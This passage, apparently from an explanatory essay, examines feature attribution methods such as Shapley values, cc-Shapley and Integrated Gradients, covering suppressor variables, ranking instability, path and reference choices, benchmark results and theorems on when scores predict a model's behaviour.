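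- Someone who changes a suppressor to get a better prediction won't change the outcome that the model predicts.

The obvious reply is that the model does use x2. Setting x2 to 0 changes the output to s + d and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing 0. An engineer who trusted a score of 0 and disconnected the second sensor would ruin the model's predictions. The earlier paper *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model from importance as a statistical relation to the target. Haufe and colleagues accept that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse and that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses.

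Haufe and colleagues still question what "using a feature" means here, since the output x1 − x2 is statistically independent of x2. In a nearly identical example, they write that interventions on the suppressor wouldn't affect the model's output at all. This is true if the intervention changes the disturbance in the world, because the changes to the two sensor readings cancel out. But changing the input x2 alone would shift the output by the full amount. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between real features and a program's inputs therefore explains much of this disagreement as well. A non-zero score for x2 correctly describes the program, but it doesn't show that x2 has something to do with the label. People often infer that it does, so Haufe and colleagues are right that the score alone can mislead them.

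Suppressors may also occur in images. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which tested attributions on watermarked photographs, points out that a network may need to detect a meaningless watermark to subtract it from the object underneath.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, combine causal knowledge with the Shapley value to remove the credit that suppressors get. Their example is a blood glucose test for diabetes, which 15% of patients have. Some patients ignored the instruction to skip breakfast, and their glucose reading is

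G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate they ate, with an average of 60, and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

Breakfast has no effect on whether someone has diabetes, but it changes how to interpret a glucose reading. If G is 149 and C is 60, the probability of diabetes is 99.8%. If C is 110 instead, the large breakfast explains enough of the reading that the probability stays at 15%. Among patients with the same glucose, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. Conditional Shapley values reflect this by giving a large breakfast a negative score, as if eating one protected against the disease.

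Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley value still treats the feature being scored as observed, but the others as set by intervention. If someone set a patient's glucose to 149, the reading would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast. Knowing C would then reveal nothing about Y, so C's score is 0. Scoring each feature on its own would also give C a score of 0, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if a label is 1 whenever two fair coins differ, knowing only one coin's result gives no information about the label.

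The method requires the causal graph, and its formula uses the probability of diabetes instead of a particular model's output. A score of 0 for breakfast correctly answers a patient who wonders whether breakfast affects their risk of diabetes, but it would mislead a hospital that wants to know whether its model would still work if nurses stopped recording what patients ate.

### When retraining changes the ranking

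Correlated features also cause a problem for people who expect a ranking of features by importance to stay the same after retraining. Both x1 and x2 fit the copied-feature data perfectly, so training could produce either model, depending on the random seed. Marginal scores rank x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no way of ranking features can avoid this without giving something up. They consider features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and overall importance scores such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values. They define three properties of a ranking:

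- Faithful: if a model's scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: for every two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

"Complete" here means that the ranking allows no ties, and has nothing to do with whether scores sum to a difference in output.

The theorem assumes that retraining can produce two models whose scores put a pair of collinear features in opposite orders. The proof is short:

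1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties, and call the two features j and k. Because the ranking is complete, it puts one above the other, say j above k.
2. Because it is stable, it puts j above k for both models.
3. One of the models gives k the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put k above j. This contradicts step 2.

The theorem matters more in practice the more often retraining reverses the order of two features. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. If two features play the same role in the data and training doesn't inherently favor either one, two retrained models will rank them in opposite orders half of the time.

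The size of the difference within one model is harder to predict. Caraker and colleagues study gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The feature chosen first absorbs most of the shared signal. By their formula, it gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other feature, where ρ is the correlation. When ρ is 0.9, this ratio is 5.3, but the ratios in their experiments were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The impossibility proof doesn't rely on this formula.

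Conditional removal doesn't generally avoid the problem. It gives exact copies the same score, but suppose x1 and x2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. At (1,1), Rozenfeld's formula for linear models gives x1 and x2 conditional scores of (0.55, 0.45) for the model that outputs x1 and (0.45, 0.55) for the model that outputs x2. The gap between the scores is much smaller than with marginal removal, but their order still reverses.

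Allowing ties avoids this problem. Caraker and colleagues train many models with different seeds, average each feature's importance, and treat two features as tied if the difference in their importance is small compared with how much that difference varies between models. They report that reversals fall below 1% with at least 25 models. In the copied-feature example, averaging the marginal scores (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) gives (1/4, 1/4), which matches the scores from conditional removal for either model.

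An averaged score describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but any single model may behave differently. A scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease should probably prefer the tie between correlated features. But when a bank refuses someone a loan, one model judged that applicant. If that model used income and ignored a correlated debt ratio, a tie between the two would misdescribe the decision. A ranking of the two features can be correct for the bank's model even if retraining would reverse it.

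## What does integrating gradients along a path measure?

The Shapley value switches each feature from absent to present in a single jump. Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the reference to the input together, in tiny steps, and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give feature i the score

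IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where x is the input, x′ is the reference and t runs from 0 to 1. The point x′ + t(x − x′) travels along the straight line between them, so at t = 0.5 every feature is halfway to its actual value. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line. Multiplying it by the feature's total change gives a score in units of output. Gradient times input has the same form with a reference of 0, but it takes the slope only at the input itself.

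### The toy models along three routes

For both toy models, the line from (0,0) to (1,1) consists of the points (t,t). In model A, min(1, x1 + x2), both slopes are 1 until t = 0.5, where the features sum to 1 and the output saturates, and 0 after that. Each slope averages 1/2 over the line, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2), and all of this credit comes from the first half of the line.

In model B, x1·x2², the slopes at (t,t) are t² and 2t². Their averages along the path, 1/3 and 2/3, are the scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that with a reference of 0, the method divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. If the exponents are 100 and 1, the features get 100/101 and 1/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives them half each.

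Other routes give other scores. If one feature moves all the way before the other starts, the scores are the same as when the Shapley value adds the features in that order:

| Route from (0,0) to (1,1) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| x1 fully, then x2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| x2 fully, then x1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

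The last row is the Shapley value. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, point out that a Shapley value with a single reference is an average over the n! routes that change one feature at a time. They also prove that it equals Integrated Gradients for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions and products of two features. The two methods differ on Model B because it multiplies three factors.

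### Why the scores sum to the difference in output

Let γ(t) be the position at time t on any smooth route from the reference to the input. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(γ(t)) · γ_i′(t).

Each term on the right is the part of the change that comes from one feature's movement at that moment. When we integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1, the left side becomes f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes a sum with one term per feature. Those terms are the scores, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is the completeness property. On the straight line, γ_i′(t) is the constant x_i − x′_i, which comes out of the integral and gives the formula above. The same argument works for any other smooth path, and each one defines its own path method.

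The 2017 proof of completeness assumes only that f is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these assumptions are not enough. Cantor's staircase function satisfies both and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, as long as the slopes exist at almost every point of the path.

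The condition on the path fails for max(x1, x2), which has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0,0) to (1,1). Just off that line the gradient exists, but a small change in the input can shift all the credit from one feature to the other. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to x2, and at (1.01, 1) it all goes to x1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves more generally that in networks with ReLUs or max functions, a tiny change to the input can change the scores disproportionately.

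Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. For model B, the 2017 paper's formula gives (0.36, 0.72) with 20 steps and (0.34, 0.68) with 100, so the totals are 1.08 and 1.02 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is wrong. The total can be correct even when individual attributions are wrong, because errors in different features can cancel.

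### Shares of a fixed total

An Integrated Gradients score measures how much of the change in output would come from one feature's movement if every feature moved from its reference value to its actual value at the same rate. The model, the input and the reference determine the total change, but how that total is divided among the features also depends on the path.

The score doesn't measure the effect of changing only this feature. For x1, the score is 1/2 in model A, where removing x1 has an effect of 0, and 1/3 in model B, where removing it has an effect of 1.

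Whether the question makes sense depends on the features. Ward and colleagues remark that nobody needs to know what a sports team would score with half a player added. So for features that are either present or absent, paths that change one feature at a time are more natural. Brightness can vary continuously, so changing it gradually is at least meaningful.

Shares can be useful even if they don't predict the effect of a change. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The identical scores led them to discover that the network's architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

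### Choosing the reference

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to nearly the whole output for the input being explained. They add that the reference should contain no signal, because a doctored photograph of something else could also give an output of zero, and the scores would then partly describe that photograph. For images they use all black pixels, and for text they set the numbers that represent each word to zero.

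A pixel that matches the reference gets an attribution of 0, even if the network depends on it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. With a black reference, the bird's dark feathers get no credit, although they may be the best evidence in the picture. With a white reference, the feathers would get credit but white pixels would not.

A network that takes a single pixel x and outputs 1 − x gives a higher output when the pixel is darker. If the pixel is black, its score is 0 with a black reference, 1 with a white one and 0.5 on average over references spread evenly between them. All three scores are correct, but they divide different totals because the output on the reference is 1 for black, 0 for white and 0.5 on average for the evenly spread references.

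Expected Gradients averages over many references instead of choosing one. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. It repeatedly draws a training example x′ and a random position t on the line from x′ to the input, computes (x_i − x′_i) times the slope at that position, and averages the results. The scores sum to the output minus its average over the training data. If the references for model B are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores at (1,1) are (0.31, 0.53). Before rounding, they sum to 0.83, because the output is 1 and the average output is 0.17.

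Erion and colleagues designed Expected Gradients to penalise a network during training if, for example, neighbouring pixels have very different scores. Drawing one reference per example at each step is enough for this, while ordinary Integrated Gradients would need dozens or hundreds of extra gradient calculations. In their comparison on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, Expected Gradients did better than Integrated Gradients on 17, but often narrowly, with 3.73 against 3.67 on the first. Their significance test treats the benchmarks as independent, which is doubtful because they all use the same kind of data and closely related measures.

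Using real images as references doesn't make every image along the path realistic. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and few networks are trained on such images.

### Choosing the route

Integrated Gradients often produces speckled maps, with high scores scattered over the background. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace some of the speckle to the straight path. In one image they examine, the output hardly changes after the first 30% of the path, yet the gradients remain large. These gradients point mostly in directions other than the path's, so their contributions cancel when summed across pixels but still affect individual pixels' scores. Gradients at different points on the path tend to resemble each other, so each pixel's errors accumulate along the path.

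Their remedy, Guided IG, chooses the route as it goes:

1. Find the pixels that have not yet reached their actual values.
2. Among these, take the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their actual values, and repeat.

In model B, both slopes are 0 at the start, but x1 has the smaller slope as soon as the features leave 0. The rule then moves x1 to 1 while x2 is still almost 0, so the scores are (0, 1). In model A, the slopes are always equal, so the features move together and both receive a score of 1/2.

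Kapishnikov and colleagues report that Guided IG beat related methods in nearly every experiment. Its cleaner maps alone are weak evidence, because Guided IG is designed to keep each pixel's contributions small whether or not the network relies on that pixel. In model B, Guided IG attributes nothing to x1, although the output would be 0 without x1.

Attributions are also no longer additive when the path depends on the model. Guided IG gives (0,1) for x1·x2² and (1,0) for x1²·x2. For x1·x2² + 2·x1²·x2, additivity would require (2,1), but Guided IG gives (3,0) because it now moves x2 first.

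Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. A pixel's value can change along the way and then return, so the pixel can receive credit even if its value is the same at both ends. For the model x1·x2, with reference (0,1) and input (1,1), only x1 changes along the straight line, so it gets all the credit. If x2 first drops to 0, then x1 rises to 1, and then x2 returns to 1, the output rises only in the last step, so x2 gets all the credit.

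Ward and colleagues defend the straight line by arguing that it usually stays closer to real data than the Shapley value's routes. They trained a classifier on 600 points with two correlated features, then added up to 200 points scattered over the rest of the space. For some inputs, the ratio between the two features' Shapley values rose from about 1 to about 6, while the straight-line scores changed much less. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that Shapley values are sensitive to regions where the model has little data. But the added points changed what the classifier learned about unusual feature combinations, and the Shapley values correctly reflect that change. Someone whose data will never include such combinations may still prefer scores that are less affected by the change.

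Other researchers use image generators to keep the route realistic. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reviews several of these methods. Manifold Integrated Gradients follows curved routes through a generator's compressed representation of images. OTFlowSHAP uses a flow model, which learns to transform noise gradually into photographs. DDPath uses a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step. Its published algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying them by the distance moved, so for the model f(x) = x, with a reference of 0 and an input of 1/2, it gives a score of 1 although the output rises by only 1/2. DiffIG steers its routes with a network trained to predict the measure used to evaluate them, but it still keeps 96% to 99% of its best result with the steering switched off.

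### Do the axioms single out the straight line?

Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients with axioms instead of experiments. They argue that when an explanation looks wrong or does badly in a test, one can't tell whether the model, the altered inputs or the attribution method is at fault. One of their axioms is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores. DeepLIFT violates this axiom. The functions ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) are equal everywhere, but at (3,1), with a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

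"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for the straight line in two steps. It first claims that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, the dummy condition and linearity (additivity extended to weighted sums). It then claims that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two features get the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same reference value and the same actual value.

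Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge one exception, the Shapley value, which satisfies the same axioms by averaging over several paths. For min(x1, x2), with an input of (1,3) and a reference of 0, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller feature along the whole path, while the Shapley value divides it equally between x1 and x2. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

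Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the first step. It relies on a theorem about sharing a project's costs, where higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks don't satisfy these restrictions, and without them the axioms allow paths that move a feature back and forth. For the model x1·x2, one such path starts at (0,0), goes around the square through (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0) back to (0,0), then goes through (0,1) to (1,1). Its scores, (2, −1), sum to 1 as they should, but x2 gets a negative score although raising it never lowers the output. This path method satisfies all four axioms, yet no average over paths that move each feature in only one direction could produce its scores.

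Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second step. Symmetry constrains the path only when two features share both a reference value and an actual value. They constructed a rule that uses the straight line in those cases and generally a curve in others. This example disproves the claim of uniqueness, though they call it artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines.

To repair the first step, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the features move from their reference values to their actual values, no score may be negative. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy condition are exactly the averages over paths that move each feature in one direction. These still include the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove that several stronger sets of conditions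 leave only Integrated Gradients:

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Those that use one path and move each feature in one direction | Symmetry, and the same scores after a change of units |
| All | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, the same scores after a change of units, and proportionality |
| All | Linearity, completeness, the dummy condition, and symmetric monotonicity |
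| All, for smooth models | Products of powers divided by exponent, and scores that converge when approximations to the model do |

Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is 0, each feature's score is proportional to its value. For model A at (1,3), Integrated Gradients gives (1/4, 3/4), as this requires, while the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the condition seems more natural for investors sharing a profit than for features of a model. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its score per unit of change isn't greater either. For networks with ReLUs, this condition must be either strengthened slightly or combined with non-decreasing positivity.

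The condition on units covers conversions such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, but not nonlinear ones. Suppose x2 in model B is the side length of a square, and an engineer rewrites the model to take the area u = x2². The model becomes x1·u, and the scores at (1,1) change from (1/3, 2/3) to (1/2, 1/2), although every prediction is the same. As Ward and colleagues note, the Shapley value is unaffected, because it uses only each feature's values at the two ends of the path.

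The repaired theorems are sound, but users still have to decide whether the conditions suit their problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best for every purpose. All of the theorems also assume that the reference has already been chosen.

### Testing the reference and the path separately

Methods that use generated routes usually change the reference too, from black to an image of noise, so an improvement could come from either. Kavak and Wachinger separate the two by writing every route as

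γ(t) = (1 − t)·x′ + t·x + ξ(t), with ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0,

where ξ(t) is the deviation from the straight line at time t.

The bent path and the straight line have the same endpoints, so by completeness both sets of scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), and the differences between them sum to zero. Bending the path can therefore only shift credit between features, while changing the reference can change the total.

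If f(x) = b + g1(x1) + … + gn(xn), the slope for each feature depends only on that feature's own value, so its score is g_i(x_i) − g_i(x′_i) on every path. The path matters only if features interact. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with x1·x2 and paths from (0,0) to (1,1), where x1's score is the area under the path and x2's is the area above it. A path along which neither feature decreases can therefore give x1 any share between 0 and 1.

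Kavak and Wachinger also examine the theory behind OTFlowSHAP, which tries to turn noise images into photographs with the lowest total transport cost. If that cost is the squared distance and the solution is exact, every image moves in a straight line, so an ideal version of the method would be Integrated Gradients with a different reference.

Their experiments compare 15 attribution methods on nine metrics, in six settings that pair three sets of photographs (ImageNet, pets and flowers) with two classifiers (the convolutional ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). Five metrics track how the prediction changes when pixels are altered, three check whether high scores fall on the object, and one checks whether the map changes with the class. The table gives average results for two of the metrics, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels and insertion restores them, both starting with the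 highest-scoring pixels and tracking the probability of the correct class.

| Reference | Route | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Straight (Integrated Gradients) | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Black | Smallest slopes first (Guided IG) | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Blurred photograph | Gradual sharpening (Blur IG) | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| Training images | Straight (Expected Gradients) | 0.174 | 0.372 |
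| Noise from a diffusion model | Generated | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Noise from a flow model | Generated | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random noise image | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One random noise image | 16 random bent routes, averaged | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| 16 random noise images | Straight, averaged | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The generated routes clearly beat Integrated Gradients with a black reference, but so does a straight line from a single image of random noise, which needs no generator. To find the cause, Kavak and Wachinger changed one part of the generated methods at a time. Each change led to 48 statistical tests per generator, because the flower photographs have no marked objects for the three localization metrics. The entries count the tests in which the change made the result better, made no detectable difference, or made it worse:

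| Change | Flow model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the generated route but keep its endpoints | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| On straight lines, swap the references between photographs | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Replace the generated route and reference with a straight line from random noise | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

Swapping the references lowered the deletion score in all 12 combinations of generator and setting, which is strong evidence that a photograph doesn't need its own matching noise image. The evidence against curved routes is more mixed. Straightening the routes helped greatly with the diffusion model. With the flow model, it did slightly more harm than good and worsened one of the pixel-altering metrics in all six settings. Kavak and Wachinger did not test routes through compressed representations, such as those of Manifold Integrated Gradients.

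They also asked whether extra computation should go to more references or more routes. Averaging straight lines from 16 noise images beat averaging 16 bent routes from one noise image in 40 of 48 tests and lost in one. They conclude that path design is "overrated", but the two metrics in the first table give path design some support. With one noise image and about 100 gradient calculations, nine short bent routes scored 0.114 on deletion and 0.398 on insertion, better than the single straight line, but did worse on the other seven metrics.

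The tests also use a reference, since the metrics fill each deleted pixel with the average colour of the dataset, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey. Kavak and Wachinger chose this colour so that it would not coincide with the black reference. But the random noise values are centred on mid-grey, so the noise references resemble the metrics' fill much more than black does. Averaging over 16 noise images strengthens the resemblance. On a linear model, it gives the same scores as using their mean as the only reference, and that mean is closer to grey than any one of the images.

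The 40 wins fit this concern. Averaging references won 29 of the 30 tests that fill in pixels, but only five of the 12 that check whether high scores fall on the object. It also won all six tests of whether the map changes with the class, which involve no filling, so the choice of fill can't explain the whole advantage. The concern applies more strongly to the comparison with black, because attributions with a black reference divide up the difference in the model's output between the photograph and a black image, while the metrics measure what happens when pixels turn grey.

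## Can an attribution score predict what happens when a feature changes?

A model with a single feature has only one path from the reference to the input, and no credit to divide among features. Suppose f(x) = 4x − 3x², with an input of x = 1 and a reference of x = 0. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, so completeness requires a score of +1, which is what Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion all give. But the slope at x = 1 is 4 − 6x = −2, so raising x to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.77, and lowering x to 0.9 raises it to 1.17.

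The score exactly predicts the effect of setting x to 0, which lowers the output by 1. But it doesn't show that the output peaks at 1.33 in between, at x = 2/3. The score would be 0 with a reference of 1/3 and −0.25 with a reference of 1/2. Someone who doesn't already know the curve can't tell which score's sign matches the slope.

Readers can easily mistake the sign of an attribution score for the direction in which the output would move if the feature increased. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says that a positive Shapley value means the feature "generally increases the output of the model", which is fair if it means that the patient's actual value raises the output above the average. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, point out that a doctor who sees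 such scores may be tempted to predict what would happen to the patient if someone acted on the highlighted feature.

### A theorem about reading scores

Perhaps a cleverer way of reading the scores would avoid the mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that none does in general, if the scores come from a method that is complete and linear. They treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test about the model's behaviour when one feature stays within a distance δ of its actual value. The null hypothesis might be that the output doesn't depend on the feature in this neighbourhood, and the alternative that it varies substantially there. A test is any rule that takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers describe its performance:

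- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.
- Specificity is the probability of not rejecting it when it is true.

Both are worst-case figures, so the test gets the sensitivity and specificity it has on the least favourable models.

A perfect test has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two sum to 1 for anyone who guesses this way, at any rejection rate. The theorem is that sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1 for every complete and linear method and every test based on its scores.

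"Linear" here means only that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends on that feature's function alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with marginal removal both qualify. Choosing a better path doesn't help, because the path doesn't affect the scores for such sums. The theorem also requires a model class that includes piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent, and a reference that can fall outside the neighbourhood.

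### Bending the model where nobody is looking

The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and then bends the model elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. Suppose that x = 1, the reference is 0, and the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Here are four networks, each made of two straight pieces that meet at 0.9:

| Near the input | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
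|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | +1 |
| Falls | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | +1 |
| Rises | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | −5 |
| Falls | 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | −5 |

A single ReLU can make each bend. Suppose a test answers "rises" with probability h when the score is +1. It is right about the first network with probability h and about the second with probability 1 − h. These probabilities sum to 1, and sensitivity and specificity are worst-case figures, so their sum can't exceed 1. Giving the test the prediction as well as the score wouldn't help, because all four networks output 1 at the input.

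If there are more features, we can add a separate function for each of the others. Because attribution is linear, changing the shape of one function doesn't change the other features' scores.

The same construction works if one of the two networks is flat near the input instead of falling. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, although researchers treated it as proof in the lung-cancer trials.

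Using a smaller neighbourhood doesn't make complete and linear methods reliable, because the model's function can bend even closer to the input. The gradient is reliable for very small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues exempt it from their result in that case.

### Average models and trained networks

One reply is that nobody deploys worst-case networks, so a theorem about them doesn't show how often an attribution score misleads people in practice.

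Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is a calculation that averages over a simple class of polynomials instead of picking the worst one, and it shows that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their proof uses a reference with a mean of zero, and the result depends on details like this. For example, suppose the model is a·x + b·x² at x = 1, where a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean 0. The slope is a + 2b. With a single reference of 0, the score is a + b, and its sign differs from the slope's about 10% of the time. If the reference values instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is b, so the score is a, and the signs differ 35% of the time. In both cases the sign is right more often than chance, but a loan applicant who acted on it would run a considerable risk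 of making things worse.

The second kind of evidence comes from trained networks. The researchers used eight datasets, some of them tables and some of them images, and trained ten networks to high accuracy on each. They computed Shapley values and Integrated Gradients for various features, then tried to use the scores for two tasks:

- Direction: would the output rise or fall if the feature increased?
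- Sensitivity to the feature: does the output vary with the feature near this input, or is it flat?

The second question matters to someone who wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. The true answers came from the network's own behaviour near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues report that the pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay close to the line for random guessing, both for the direction task on a table of wine measurements and for the other task on CIFAR-10 photographs. Some tests were right more than half of the time, but the scores gave no advantage over guessing, which can also be right that often. If the output rises with a feature in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time.

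The experiments are separate evidence from the theory, because a worst-case theorem implies nothing about the networks that ordinary training produces. The paper's description of their result as what the theory prescribes therefore isn't quite right. The experiments are probably more worrying for practitioners than the theorem, since they answer the objection that only contrived networks cause trouble. However, they concern small changes around an input and don't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing a feature.

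### Knowing that a model is simple

The score is more useful if we know something about the model in advance. Suppose we know that the slope of a one-feature model never changes by more than 6 per unit of x. A score of +1 means that the slope averages 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The slope at x = 1 can differ from that average by at most 3, so it lies between −2 and 4. It could still be positive or negative, whereas a score above 3 would guarantee a positive slope. The model 4x − 3x² is at the lower end of the range, with a slope of −2 at x = 1.

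With the same knowledge, we can use the gradient to predict the effect of larger changes. If the slope is −2 and changes by at most 6 per unit, it must stay negative for any change in x smaller than 1/3, in either direction. In this example, the slope reaches 0 exactly 1/3 away, at x = 2/3.

Günther and colleagues prove general results of this sort for tabular data. They imagine someone who knows a model's class, such as decision trees, and its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it lets this person rule out some pattern of predictions on a sample of other inputs that they couldn't rule out from the class and the prediction alone.

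By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny ripple at the input can change the slope without affecting predictions elsewhere. Limiting the slope doesn't fix this, but also limiting how fast the slope can change makes gradients informative. Shapley values with marginal removal are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative if the depth is limited. A Shapley value depends only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each of a finite sample of other points in a tiny region and give it any prediction, while keeping the original scores.

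This holds even for a sum of single-feature trees, where each Shapley value equals that feature's function minus its average. It also holds after any finite number of explanations. Without knowing more about the model, someone who collects the scores for a thousand loan applicants still can't rule out any pattern of predictions for the next hundred.

The results therefore point to the generality of the models, rather than particular methods, as the source of the problem. Completeness doesn't fully explain it, since gradients generally lack completeness and have the same problem. An altered case that receives a different prediction can also be uninformative, because it describes only one point. The closest such case is informative for every class of models that Günther and colleagues consider, because everything nearer to the input must have the original prediction. But practical programs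 usually search for a nearby case and don't guarantee that it is the closest.

An explanation is uninformative in this sense if it rules out no possibility, but people often learn from evidence that only makes a possibility unlikely. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. An informative explanation, meanwhile, may carry very little information. Their proof for trees of depth K uses samples with about 2ᴷ points, or more than a million at depth 20. A limit on depth or curvature also helps only if the person reading the scores knows about it. Lenders rarely publish such limits, and for a large neural network they may not know a useful one themselves.

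### Asking the model directly

For 4x − 3x², evaluating the model at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to show which small change would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend working this way, by deciding which question to answer and then querying the model directly at the relevant inputs.

They give a guarantee for the question of whether the output varies with a feature. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect changes of at least ε within a distance δ of the input. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, a test with n queries has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

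1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Specificity is perfect because a flat model never returns two different outputs. For L = 10, δ = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives a sensitivity above 95% with 14 queries. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the largest change lies inside the range, not at its edge.

Spacing the queries evenly avoids the problem. If the output can't change by more than 10 per unit, it needs a distance of at least 0.1 to change by 1, so it must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.1 long. With twenty queries placed 0.1 apart, ten on each side of the input, at least one falls within that stretch.

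Testing 20 values of each feature in a table with 20 features takes 400 queries, which most models can answer quickly. Changing two features together takes 76,000, because there are 190 pairs and each needs a grid of 20 by 20 values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels needs about a million queries just to change one pixel at a time, and few people want to know about single pixels. An analyst has to choose a smaller set of questions, such as what happens when a watermark disappears.

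The guarantee also requires a value for L. Without one, no finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike in the model's output between two queried points. Each query still gives the correct answer for the change it tests. Computing a Shapley value also takes many evaluations of the model, but averages them into a number that may not predict what happens when a feature changes.

### Advice for people whom a model refuses

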